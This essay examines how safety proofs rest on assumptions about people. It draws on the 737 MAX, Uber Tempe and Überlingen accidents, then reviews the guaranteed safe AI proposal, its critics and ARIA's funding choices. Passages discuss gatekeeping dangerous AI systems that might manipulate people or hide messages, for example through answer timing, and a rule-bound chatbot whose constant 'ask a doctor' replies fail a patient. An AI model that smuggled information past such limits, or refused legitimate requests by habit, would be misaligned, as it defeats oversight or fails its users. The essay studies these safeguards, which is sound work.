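A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor activated MCAS, software that pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. Boeing had added MCAS because the new model's larger engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Two sensors measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, and a high reading from either was enough to activate MCAS. If the pilots moved the stabiliser back with their trim switches and the reading stayed high, MCAS moved it again after five seconds.

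The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple* (2019) draws on the preliminary accident reports to examine how Boeing assessed this risk. Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser, counteract it at once without exceptional skill, and then follow a memorised procedure, whose main step is to switch off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser. Boeing therefore classified unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". This classification determined how strict the requirements were for the systems that supported MCAS, so the assumption about pilots also affected how reliable the machine had to be.

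Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator, but the engineers moved the stabiliser directly and did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause this movement. In the real flights, the same fault also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The airline pilots therefore had to work out which of several warnings mattered most, while the test pilots had only one problem to recognise.

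Crews responded to the fault in three different ways:

- On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew countered several movements before the captain switched off the motor. He switched it on again, the problem returned, and he switched it off for the rest of the flight. The crew landed safely.
- On the flight that crashed, MCAS moved the stabiliser more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered it each time, but the last few corrections were incomplete.
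- The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches and apparently used them, but the stabiliser was still out of position and they had to keep pulling on the controls. About half a minute before the crash, the recorded data suggest that the motor was on again. MCAS then pushed the nose down once more.

A proof that MCAS could not cause a crash would have needed a similar assumption about the pilots, unless it showed that the sensors could not wrongly trigger the software. It would also have had to state how much of each stabiliser movement the pilots undo. If they undo 80 per cent every time, five activations leave the stabiliser as far out of position as one activation that nobody counters, so a pilot may respond quickly to every movement and still lose control.

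Researchers use computer-checked operator models to find mode confusion. These models could represent a pilot who attends to the wrong warning, but only if the modeller includes the other warnings, which Boeing's simulator test left out. Changing the machine would remove much of the dependence on pilots. The sensors disagreed by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flights and 59 degrees on the Ethiopian one, so software that compared them could have switched MCAS off, whatever the pilots understood.

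### The supervisor in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at a point with no crossing. The person in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and brake in an emergency. According to the NTSB, she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about six seconds before the impact until one second before it.

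The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 45 mph (20 m/s). The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber's design did not allow emergency braking that could only make a crash less severe, so from then on the car depended entirely on the operator. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph (17 m/s). If it had been travelling at that speed with 1.2 seconds left and had started braking at 7 m/s² 0.3 seconds later, it would have hit her at about 9 m/s.

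Safety depended on the operator noticing the danger several seconds before the software did, which is a much stronger assumption than that she would respond when the car needed her. Even with no reaction time, a car at 17 m/s that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 2.5 seconds to stop, so an operator who waited for the software to give up could not have prevented the crash. She was on her second run of the test route that evening, and the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, against which Uber had no effective measures.

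A second assumption was that pedestrians would not jaywalk. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian In Fatal* quotes the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Herzberg's crossing was illegal, so a proof that covers only lawful movements would also have left her out at first. Koschi and Althoff's prediction method stops assuming that a person will obey a traffic rule once that person is seen to break it. With that method, the car would have had to allow for her crossing once it recognised her as a pedestrian in the road, but the Uber software never recognised her as one.

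Uber also deactivated Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking while its software was driving. It had put two operators in each car, but removed the second after installing a tablet that simplified supervision. A camera recorded the remaining operator, but managers rarely checked the recordings. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and began to monitor operators' attention in real time. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019) reports that the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described the failures of both the machine and the operator as symptoms of an ineffective safety culture at Uber.

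### Safety as control of an organisation

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who analysed the autopilot's altitude overshoot with Everett Palmer, generalises Sumwalt's point in her 2011 book *Engineering a Safer World*. She treats safety as a problem of control, in which a hierarchy of controllers is supposed to enforce a system's safety constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. Regulators control companies, managers control operations, and pilots or software control the machine. Instructions pass down the hierarchy, and information about their effects passes back up.

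Each controller, human or automatic, acts on a model of whatever it controls. An accident can happen even when no component breaks, if an instruction is missing, wrong, badly timed or stopped too soon, or if the model no longer matches reality. At Überlingen, BFU found no technical defect in either aircraft and no sign of a TCAS malfunction. The controller saw the Tupolev begin to descend, considered the conflict solved and turned to his other screen. His model was wrong because the Boeing crew's report that they were also descending did not reach him.

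Leveson also argues that organisations tend to drift towards higher risk, an idea she takes partly from the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen. Managers are under constant pressure to save money and increase output. They cut a budget, leave a post empty or simplify a procedure, and each change seems reasonable because nothing goes wrong straight away. New employees then learn the changed practice as the normal one.

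An analyst can describe almost any accident in Leveson's terms afterwards, so a good fit is weak evidence for her theory. But her claim about drift is specific enough to compare with the history of a workplace, and Zurich fits it closely. The air traffic company once scheduled three controllers for the night shift, so that two could work while the third took a break. Controllers got into the unofficial habit of taking longer breaks when there was little traffic. Staff shortages later led the company to schedule only two, but the long breaks continued, which left one controller working alone. Managers knew about this for years. Refresher courses planned for every six months took place once a year.

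On the night of the collision, planned technical work made this arrangement more dangerous. The radar system was in a reduced mode without its visual conflict warning, which would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. Technicians had also disconnected the direct telephone lines. A controller in Karlsruhe, whose own system had warned him, tried eleven times to call Zurich. The company's risk managers did not know about the work, so they had not assessed it. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the company accepted that it had not been running its controller training and safety management properly.

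### Drift after the proof

A proof written when Zurich had three controllers on the night shift could have assumed that two were always at work. The later changes would have broken that assumption, but nothing in the equipment or software would have changed to prompt engineers to recheck the proof.

Managers who judged the arrangement by its safety record would probably not have noticed the problem either. Suppose one conflict a night needs correcting, a controller working alone misses one in 10,000, and a second controller would catch nine out of ten of those. One controller then misses a conflict about once in 27 years, and two miss one about once in 270 years. The risk is ten times as high with one controller, but one controller still has an 83 per cent chance of going five years without missing a conflict, compared with 98 per cent for two.

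A runtime monitor can check some of these assumptions directly:

| Assumption | What happened | What a monitor could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Two controllers are at work | One went to rest | Only one controller is logged in |
| A visual warning shows conflicts | Technicians changed the radar mode | The warning is unavailable |
| The angle-of-attack reading is right | One sensor failed | The two sensors disagree |
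| The operator watches the road | She watched her phone | Her eyes are off the road |
| Pilots put TCAS before the controller | They followed the controller | The aircraft moves the wrong way |
| Pilots recognise a stabiliser fault | Several warnings competed for their attention | The motor is still on |

The Zurich controller did not know that the visual warning was unavailable, and his screen did not show it. BFU recommended adding such an indication, which would be a simple runtime monitor. In Tempe, a monitor could have stopped the car in time. If the car had started to brake once the operator had looked away for two seconds, it would have had about 70 metres left, and it needed about 50 metres to stop from 45 mph at 4 m/s².

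For the last two assumptions in the table, a monitor can detect only that people are not responding as expected, because it cannot measure what they believe. That may still be early enough. At Überlingen, for example, a reversal of the TCAS advice could have come in time. The monitor also needs a safe fallback, and an air traffic control centre cannot stop the aircraft. The centre handling the Überlingen flights could have called the second controller back, or kept the telephone lines connected until he returned.

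Slower changes are harder to turn into a signal. No sensor measures whether a shorter training programme is still good enough, or whether staff feel free to report mistakes. Some controllers in Zurich did not use the internal reporting system because they feared punishment. In Leveson's terms, managers had lost part of the information that should have reached them from staff. A low number of reports could have meant either that the control room was safe or that people were afraid to report.

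### What accident reports leave out

Accident reports cannot show how often an assumption fails, because investigators rarely write reports about flights on which the crew followed TCAS and landed normally. If pilots responded correctly to a fault 99 times out of 100, a collection of crash reports might contain only the hundredth case. The safe Lion Air flight appears in the NTSB's analysis mainly because the same aircraft crashed on its next flight. Two crashes in three flights with the fault are therefore not a reliable estimate of how often crews in general would have failed. For TCAS, radar records of pilots' responses give a much better estimate than the Überlingen collision does.

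Investigators also know the outcome, which can make a warning look clearer than it was at the time. Their claims about what would have prevented an accident depend on simulation or judgement. Eurocontrol could replay the recorded flight paths, so the finding that the aircraft could have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS is fairly strong. The belief that the Tupolev's crew would have obeyed TCAS if the controller had said nothing is much harder to test.

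Engineers who favour formal verification can reply that these accidents are an argument for proofs, because a proof requires written assumptions, and an auditor can check only assumptions that are written down. The Tempe accident supports this reply, since anyone who had to write "the operator will prevent a collision that the software recognises 1.2 seconds in advance" would have seen that this was physically impossible at that speed. The evidence from Zurich also supports it. The company's written rules for a controller working alone during the day required a supervisor to monitor the traffic load, and Swiss investigators and the regulator questioned those rules after two incidents. The night-time practice had no written rules and no risk assessment, and an independent audit in December 2000 reported no critical safety problems.

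The 737 MAX accidents show the limits of this reply. Boeing had written down its assumptions about pilots, which matched official guidance, and the Federal Aviation Administration accepted the assessment that rested on them. Because the assumptions were in writing, the NTSB could identify what had gone wrong and recommend that manufacturers of other airliners re-examine them, but by then 346 people had died. A joint study by the regulator and the industry had warned in 2002 that methods for validating assumptions about human responses needed to improve. In 2019 the NTSB was still asking the regulator to develop such methods.

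## World models that contain people: guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Boeing had to make an assumption about how trained pilots would respond to one fault. A general-purpose AI system gives answers, plans and advice to anyone who uses it, so a proof that it does no harm would need assumptions about all of those people and what they do next. Dalrymple and colleagues proposed guaranteed safe AI in 2024 as a way to obtain such proofs. Their paper discusses how to model people mainly in one paragraph, and how widely the proposal applies depends largely on whether that paragraph is right.

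### What the proposal requires

The proposal has the same three components as the train proof and sets a condition for each. The safety specification should express how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must provide a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee can be a proof, a bound on a probability, or an estimate that approaches the right answer as computing time increases. The world model should include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, overapproximate those effects.

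Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, turned the idea into a workflow called a gatekeeper. This document is the founding thesis of a research programme that he directed at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. The workflow has four steps:

1. Experts and AI assistants write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a safety specification, and people audit both.
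2. Developers train an AI system to do the task in a way that is easy to verify.
3. Another AI system searches for a proof that the trained system stays within the accepted risk.
4. A simple program, itself formally verified, checks the proof. The trained system goes into use only if it passes.

The statement to prove has the form

P(harm | C) ≤ p for every C in I,

where p is the accepted risk and I is the set of all conditions that the modellers consider plausible. This leaves two ways to include a person. The modellers can describe her behaviour by probabilities, which then affect P. Or they can leave it open, by adding a separate condition C to the set for each thing she might do.

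Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. The last column of the table adds an invented example of what each might contain about a person.

| Level | World model | Example for a person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data | Nothing explicit |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect | A neural network that imitates users |
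| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against models made by people | Learned theories of when users follow advice |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | A distribution of response times that psychologists have checked |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics | Nobody can walk through a locked steel door |
| 5 | None; the proof covers every possible world | She may do anything |

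At the top levels, the model contains almost nothing about what people decide. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore expect real systems to use stronger models for the engineering and weaker ones for the social domain. But when a proof depends on both, the weaker model limits the guarantee. If a robot arm has a level 4 model and the worker beside it has a level 2 model, the claim that the arm won't hit her is only as reliable as the level 2 model.

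### Leaving people's behaviour open

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate. They note that such a model would amount to artificial general intelligence. A program that could predict what any engineer would write, for example, could do the engineer's job.

They solve this with nondeterminism, replacing the train's set of possible accelerations with a set of possible behaviours for each person. Some of these behaviours may involve chance. The model remains interpretable because an auditor can understand "she may press any button" without knowing any psychology.

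However, the paper does not discuss how large this set has to be, or what the system can still do once the proof covers it. If H is the set of behaviours, the actions that a verifier can prove safe are

A(H) = {a : P(harm | a, h) ≤ p for every h in H}.

Adding a behaviour to H can remove actions from A(H) but can never add any.

One of the paper's examples is a household robot that brings things to people who need support and must ensure that no harm comes to them. Suppose someone asks it for a cup of tea. If the safety proof must cover anything she might do with the cup, it must cover her pouring the tea over her arm, so the robot can serve tea only at a temperature that does not scald, perhaps 45°C. If she asks for a kitchen knife, the robot must refuse. This is the freezing robot problem again, but here the restrictions are permanent, whereas a car that stops for a pedestrian can drive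 on once she has left.

To allow hot tea, the modeller has to exclude some behaviour, for example by assuming that nobody spills more than one cup in 1,000. H then contains every spill rate from zero up to that limit. But the limit is an empirical claim about people. Someone has to measure how often they spill, and the claim may stop being true as the robot's owner gets older. The limit also allows considerable harm. If 100,000 robots each serve three cups a day, people could spill 300 cups of hot tea a day without anyone exceeding it.

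A wide set can also make a helpful person look like a hazard. Suppose an AI system drafts treatment plans, one in 10,000 plans contains a dangerous error, and a doctor reviews them all. If she catches between 80 and 99 per cent of the errors, a dangerous plan gets past her between once in 50,000 and once in a million plans. The proof can establish only the worse figure. If the modeller makes no assumption about how many errors she catches, that figure returns to one in 10,000. If the model also allows her to change correct plans, she might add an error to every one, so the proof cannot establish any useful limit.

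Two of the paper's examples avoid these difficulties by leaving out what people do. The household robot's world model covers the layout of homes, the tasks and the robot's constraints, but not the people who might trip over the robot. The model for a medical diagnosis system covers the human body and its environment, but not whether the patient takes the medicine. The self-driving car example does call for models of people and their preferences, some of which would come from data.

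Dalrymple and colleagues also reply to the charge that the world is too complicated to model. One reply is that the model can include its own uncertainty, which leads to the (1 − ε)^n bound. Another is that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI system that reliably carries out complicated plans, and if that is possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. The second argument does not follow for people, because a fraudster can profit by deceiving one person in 1,000 while understanding the other 999 badly, whereas a safety proof needs a model that holds for all 1,000 and that an auditor can check.

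They add that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes these beliefs explicit. But explicit assumptions can still be wrong, as Boeing's were about its pilots.

### A proof about a model

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Nora Ammann, 2025) answers the main objections to the proposal, which Ammann co-wrote. One critic, Andrew Dickson, objects that any proof will apply only to a simplified and uncertain representation of the world. His example is the lander that carried the Perseverance rover to Mars. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but no guarantee that the landing would succeed or that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer.

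Ammann accepts that the guarantees are about a model, but replies that the model has to be sound and does not have to be exact. If the model includes only an upper bound of 50 degrees on a temperature, it is correct whether the real temperature is 20 or 49, and that bound may be enough for the proof. For the same reason, engineers do not have to measure every detail of the starting conditions.

World models also don't have to include every small-scale process. Ammann's example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, but approximating it with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most people. She acknowledges that nobody has certified how large the error from this simplification can be, and suggests that a runtime monitor could switch to a backup controller if reality departed from the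 model.

This is a good reply to Dickson where engineers can find and measure a limit, as they can for temperatures and brakes. The table-tennis robot is a weaker example, because it can lose many points to errors in its model and still win. Its opponents also have no reason to change their habits to exploit a gap in a safety proof.

Ammann takes her best example from biology, in reply to Dickson's claim that people should not expect DNA synthesis machines to be provably safe. She argues that to show a virus cannot infect people, it would be enough to model a patch of cell membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres, rather than a whole human body, and check each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair lets the virus into the cell, it cannot infect anyone. The test is beyond current capabilities, and Ammann concedes that it would also reject some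 useful gene therapies.

Even so, this overapproximation could leave many useful actions available, because harmless sequences would pass. The model includes human cells but can leave out human decisions, because the machine would refuse a dangerous sequence to everybody. The proof would therefore hold whatever the customer intended.

### Limiting the information that reaches a person

Ammann explains that the proposal is meant for AI systems that may be too dangerous to deal with directly, partly because they could model and exploit human psychology. In the comments on Ammann's post, one reader asked how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. One partial answer in the discussion is to limit how much the AI system can communicate.

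This answer builds on Ammann's proposed measure against hidden messages. The AI system must prove that its solution is correct and that no other exists. It can then only give that solution or decline to answer, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information. The limit can be looser where several solutions are acceptable. A choice among k solutions conveys up to log₂ k bits, or about 10 bits for a system that picks one of 1,000 equally good timetables.

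Another commenter turned this into a model of people, in which a person is safe from manipulation as long as she receives fewer than N bits. The same commenter pointed out that nobody knows a safe value for N, that 1,000 bits in a minute may be more dangerous than 1,000 bits over a year, and that the system could pass on extra information through the time it takes to answer.

Another problem is that the limit covers only what the system can hide in its choice of answer. If a question has one correct answer and that answer is dangerous, the system can give it without exceeding the limit. The method is also far from workable for conversation. English text carries roughly one bit of information per letter, so a 300-word reply contains something like 1,500 bits, and a question such as how to break bad news to a parent has no single correct answer.

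### Where the difficulty goes

Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where the 2024 paper was drafted, and later gave a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. In his comment on Ammann's post, he calls it "risible" to claim that sound overapproximations can be feasible and still prove anything useful. He describes the proposal as "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration. He also complains that its advocates talk about well-understood, closed domains when arguing that it is feasible, but about rigorous guarantees for near-future AI when arguing that it is important.

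His criticism implies that a proof would free people from having to trust the AI system only by making them trust a model of everything it affects. Steve Omohundro, another of the paper's authors, partly agrees. He accepts that directly verifying a large language model's internal calculations is unlikely to be practical. A gatekeeper would instead require the language model to submit a proof with each solution, and proofs are easy to check.

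Omohundro replies that engineers already deal with the world's complexity by designing things that are simple enough to model. Chip manufacturers, for example, follow design rules that give strong guarantees about how a chip will behave. His answer for DNA synthesis is simpler than Ammann's. A biosafety board lists the permitted sequences, and the proof has to show only that the machine cannot make any others, not that the listed ones are safe.

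This solution illustrates Hatfield-Dodds's point, because it leaves the hard judgements about biology to the board. But moving the difficulty can be worthwhile, because the board can spend an hour on each of 10,000 sequences, about five years' work for one person, and machines everywhere can then apply its decisions without error. The same approach would fail for a chatbot. If a 300-word reply contains about 1,500 bits, there are around 2^1500 possible replies, far too many for a board to list.

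Design rules also depend on control over the design. A manufacturer can reject a chip layout that breaks the rules, but a software company doesn't have that kind of control over its customers. It can only restrict what they can do through its product, as the list of sequences does.

The gatekeeper also moves some of the difficulty to auditors. Dalrymple requires teams of people to audit the world models, because every proof relies on those models. Suppose a large model contains 200 errors and each of two auditors misses 10 per cent. About two errors remain if the auditors miss them independently, but 20 remain if both rely on the same AI-written summary and so miss the same ones. Automation bias could therefore weaken the guarantee even where the model contains no people.

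Hatfield-Dodds considers runtime monitoring an excellent idea, but says it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The second claim is too strong, because a conditional guarantee is most useful when something checks its conditions. But the word "guaranteed" does suggest that no check is needed, and another commenter calls the name a misnomer for an approach that provides one layer of protection among several.

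### Events that no model included

Dietterich objects that a proof of safety in an open world would require perfect knowledge of one's own ignorance. To use the (1 − ε)^n bound, for example, someone has to supply ε, the chance that the model is wrong, and this has to account for events that nobody has thought of. Past surprises can be used to estimate ε only if the future resembles the past, and a widely used AI system may change how people behave.

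Ammann does not claim to have that knowledge. She replies that engineers can keep a system safe while proving less. They can specify which states the system must avoid in a particular setting, without defining safety in general. They also do not need to prove that a powerful AI controller will always avoid those states. In a design called the black-box simplex architecture, a verifier checks before each action that a simple backup controller could still bring the system to safety afterwards. Pek and colleagues' safety layer similarly keeps a verified braking manoeuvre in reserve.

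Such a proof covers only the next few steps, which leaves less time for unforeseen events. This is a convincing reply for a machine that can stop. For an industrial robot, standing still is usually safe, whatever unexpected event occurs nearby.

Advice is different because it often can't be undone. Once someone has read a sentence, no backup controller can make her forget it, and she may act on it a minute or a year later. The system could send a correction, but the proof would then have to assume that she reads and believes it. Looking one step ahead may be enough to verify the machine's behavior, but a verifier that does only this can miss harm that happens long after the advice is given.

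### Why a power grid is easier than a chatbot

Ammann concedes much of what the critics argue when she describes the proposal's scope. She considers the proposal best suited to areas that scientists understand well and that are not dominated by chaotic dynamics, and less suitable where the outcome depends on individual people's actions in a way that averages cannot capture. She also does not think it is promising for chatbots, because natural language is so open-ended that formally specifying safety seems intractable.

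She sees power grids, supply chains and research processes as good applications. People affect all of these, but usually in large numbers. Suppose a million households use 1 kilowatt each on average, with a standard deviation of 1 kilowatt. If they behave independently, total demand averages 1,000 megawatts with a standard deviation of 1 megawatt. A reserve of 6 megawatts, or 0.6 per cent of average demand, would almost always be enough, and the grid's operator wouldn't need to model why each household uses electricity. With only 100 households, the standard deviation would be 10 per cent of average demand.

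Nondeterminism alone would not achieve this. If each household may use as much as its main fuse allows, say 15 kilowatts, the proof has to cover a demand of 15,000 megawatts. The much smaller reserve depends on the assumption that households act independently, which is an empirical claim about people. If the correlation between every two households is 0.01, the standard deviation of total demand rises from 1 to about 100 megawatts.

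Cold weather, a televised football final or the AI system itself can cause such a correlation. If the system sends every household the same signal that electricity is cheap, and a tenth of them switch on a 3-kilowatt heater, demand rises by 300 megawatts. Supply chains have a similar weakness, because a rumour of a shortage can send shoppers who usually buy independently to the shops all on the same day.

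A grid does have a fallback that does not depend on people, because its operator can disconnect some areas to protect the rest. A proof could therefore show that the equipment will not be damaged whatever the pattern of demand, but not that nobody will lose power.

Ammann also argues that many narrow applications could add up to broad coverage, and that securing infrastructure would reduce the damage that hostile people or AI systems could do. One commenter asked her what fraction of economically valuable work would be possible under the proposal's restrictions. Dalrymple had argued that competing developers would not agree to use powerful AI only with such guarantees unless the approach made superhuman AI safe to release in less than 15 years and, until then, delivered more than 5 per cent of the value of unrestricted AI.

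### What ARIA chose to fund

A commenter defending the proposal against the charge of vaporware said the projects funded by ARIA and others should serve as tests. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million. The goal in its original thesis was a demonstration in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid, where full deployment could be worth billions of pounds.

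Dalrymple's conditions for the first applications made individual behaviour an unlikely subject. The science had to be largely settled, detailed measurements had to be possible, and the outcome had to remain predictable despite small differences at the start. The difficulty was supposed to come mainly from the number of components. But the areas under consideration still included robots in human environments and control systems for medical devices.

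In a revised version, Dalrymple widened the range of guarantees the programme would consider to include estimates that are certain to become correct only with unlimited computing time, provided that they incorporate adversarial training. These correspond to level 7 on the 2024 paper's 0-to-10 scale for verifiers, below the minimum of level 8 that the paper requires for strong guarantees.

In a call for proposals, ARIA (2024) offered £5.4 million to ten teams for a first phase of work on applications and planned a second phase of £8.4 million. ARIA also invited applications for a single £18 million grant to develop the machine-learning part of the workflow, with a deadline of 1 October 2025.

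ARIA then cancelled that grant. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an ARIA interview from November 2025, Dalrymple explains that AI models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the necessary capabilities would probably arrive without special funding. He had also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select none of the applicants. The programme would instead expand its mathematical tools beyond the control of physical systems, to areas such as software and hardware verification. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems.

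Ammann, who had become programme director by May 2026, moves the £18 million into the tools in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) and makes cybersecurity the first application. She considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before and emphasises making society resilient more. Robots in human environments, healthcare delivery and triage appear only in an appendix of possible applications.

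In the new thesis, Ammann is also more cautious about scientific models in fields such as epidemiology and macroeconomics, where results depend on how people behave. Ammann writes that verification in these fields may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A consistent model of an epidemic contains no contradictions, but it may still be wrong about how many people will stay at home.

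The web page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme lists one open funding call, for cybersecurity. Teams will build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will try to break it. ARIA also funds six teams from fields such as economics, law and philosophy to study how specifications and verification can reflect society's values. That work concerns what people consider acceptable, not what they will do with a system's output.

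These decisions are only weak evidence that modelling people is infeasible. ARIA's stated reasons are the speed of AI progress, the growing threat of cyberattacks and the faster feedback available in information technology. Neither director says that human behaviour proved too difficult. But both chose a first demonstration in which the proof can hold with almost no assumptions about how the people involved behave.

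A verified firewall can allow for an attacker who sends any sequence of messages, because it can reject forged messages and still let genuine ones through. Nondeterminism works well here because the firewall remains useful even when the model includes every behaviour the connection allows. There is a precedent in a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

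A working firewall would meet Hatfield-Dodds's demand for a demonstration, at least for software. It would not protect against an employee giving her password to a caller, because the attacker's messages would then look genuine. To cover that case, the proof would need an assumption about how often employees do this.

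## Specifying harm that passes through a person's decision

The effects of advice, text and code depend on people's decisions much more than the effects of a firewall do. A safety proof about these outputs must either model the recipient or cover only the system's own conduct.

### Responsible conduct instead of absence of harm

In *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, Manheim gives the example of an AI system that explains how to make a biological weapon. The system would not cause harm itself, but it would enable a malicious person to do so. Manheim takes RSS as evidence that engineers can define responsible behaviour precisely within one domain, and he proposes doing the same in others. Where the law already forbids an act, the rule for AI systems could closely follow the law. He argues that it would certainly be illegal for a person to materially help someone commit a bioterror attack,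 so developers could prohibit AI systems from doing so too.

This would greatly simplify the proof, which would no longer require predicting whether an attack succeeds or modelling how a new pathogen affects the human body. Manheim considers such a model effectively impossible to build. Formalising "material help" is still difficult, and he suggests that the system should answer only when it is reasonably sure that answering is safe. The system would then wrongly refuse far more requests than it wrongly answers, much as many people hold back when unsure whether something is legal.

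Suppose a system receives a million biology questions a day, ten of them from people planning an attack. If it refuses 5 per cent of the harmless questions and 99.9 per cent of the dangerous ones, it turns away about 50,000 harmless questions a day and answers a dangerous one about once in 100 days. But an attacker can rephrase a question and try again. If each attempt independently has a one in 1,000 chance of getting an answer, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one.

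The legal rule is also hard to use in a safety proof, because in many legal systems, whether someone has criminally assisted an attack depends on what she knew or intended. A lecturer who explains how a toxin works commits no crime if a student later misuses the explanation, but she may if she knew about his plan. A verifier cannot detect this difference from the text of the explanation. Developers could instead list topics that the system must not explain to anyone, but that rule would be stricter than the law and would prevent the lecturer from using the system to prepare her class.

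Manheim acknowledges that his proposal has limits. He expects the rules needed for the risks of autonomous AI systems to differ substantially from human law. For example, no law governs when a person may copy herself to another computer. Someone would have to define what counts as safe before a system could be proved safe. He also says that such guarantees would not stop people from doing dangerous things in ways they do not cover, or a strongly superhuman AI from finding "devious edge cases".

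### A question about paracetamol

Driving is suited to a specification of conduct because its rules are largely settled, a safe following distance depends on only a few variables, a car's log can show whether it kept that distance, and when a violation causes a crash, it usually does so within seconds. Medical advice, such as a chatbot telling a woman with flu how much paracetamol she can take, has these features only in part.

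This question has a settled rule. The usual maximum for a healthy adult is 4 grams in 24 hours, or eight 500-milligram tablets, and a program could check that no answer recommends more. Many other questions have no agreed answer. Careful doctors may disagree about whether a particular headache needs a hospital visit or can wait until morning, and whoever writes the specification would have to choose between their views.

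The number of variables is a bigger problem. The RSS formula for following distance uses two speeds and four parameters, and the car can measure the speeds itself. A safe dose of paracetamol can depend on the woman's weight, her liver, how much she drinks and what else she takes. Many cold remedies also contain paracetamol. If she takes eight tablets containing 4 grams in total and four sachets containing 1 gram each, she has taken 8 grams, twice the maximum, even though the chatbot's answer was correct. The chatbot can find out about the sachets only if she mentions them. Covering every combination of medicines in advance is impractical, because 1,000 medicines form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three.

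An auditor can check some rules from the transcript alone, such as a rule that the chatbot must ask about other medicines before stating a dose. To check whether a chatbot advised as a careful pharmacist would, the auditor has to ask pharmacists, who may disagree. Developers who want a proof will therefore tend to use the first kind of rule, but a chatbot can follow every such rule and still put the important warning so late in a long answer that the user misses it.

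Liver damage from an overdose also typically becomes apparent only after a day or more, when the conversation is over. The chatbot cannot detect the damage and has no equivalent of a car's brake. Unless the woman or her doctor reports what happened, the developer does not find out that the rules were inadequate.

Perfect compliance would guarantee less for a chatbot and a patient than it does for road users. Under RSS, two road users who can see each other cannot collide if both follow the rules. But a patient can still be harmed when she and the chatbot both behave responsibly, because she may have a liver disease that neither knows about. A proof that the chatbot followed its rules would help settle who was to blame, but it would not imply that patients are safe, even if everyone else followed the rules too.

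The rules must also include duties, not only prohibitions. A chatbot that answers every medical question with "ask a doctor" never recommends a wrong dose, but it fails a man with chest pain who asks whether he can wait until Monday to see one. The specification would need a duty to tell him to call an ambulance, just as RSS needs a duty to avoid accidents that other people would cause.

Developers could still verify a narrower system that asks a fixed list of questions and then chooses from answers that pharmacists have approved. They could prove that it never states a dose before the woman has answered the questions, but they would have to give up the free conversation that makes a chatbot useful.

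### A game between a person and an AI system

Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, take the other approach and include the recipient in the model. They define safety as meeting a person's critical needs at all times, and treat these needs as constraints that the system may not trade against being helpful. The two roboticists, who also worked on the drone that loses confidence in its predictions, describe a conversation as a game with five elements:

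1. **The state** has three parts: the outside world, the person's beliefs and intentions, and the AI system's internal representation of the interaction. The system has direct access only to its own representation, which for a chatbot might be a numerical encoding of the conversation so far.
2. **The moves** of the AI system are its outputs, such as a sentence or an online purchase. The person's moves include replies and actions outside the conversation. Both players' moves can change what she believes.
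3. **The allowed actions** are those that the model expects the person might take in a given situation. The set may contain everything she could do, or it may leave out reckless behaviour, such as taking a harmful action when she knows the consequences.
4. **The failure set** contains the situations that violate a critical need, such as injury or financial ruin. It can come from designers' rules, common sense, what a person says about herself (an allergy, for example), or what the system infers from her behaviour.
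5. **The value** V of a state says whether the system can still avoid failure from there.

To define V, Bajcsy and Fisac use a margin ℓ, which is negative inside the failure set:

V(z) = max over AI strategies, min over allowed human behaviour, of the smallest ℓ reached at any time.

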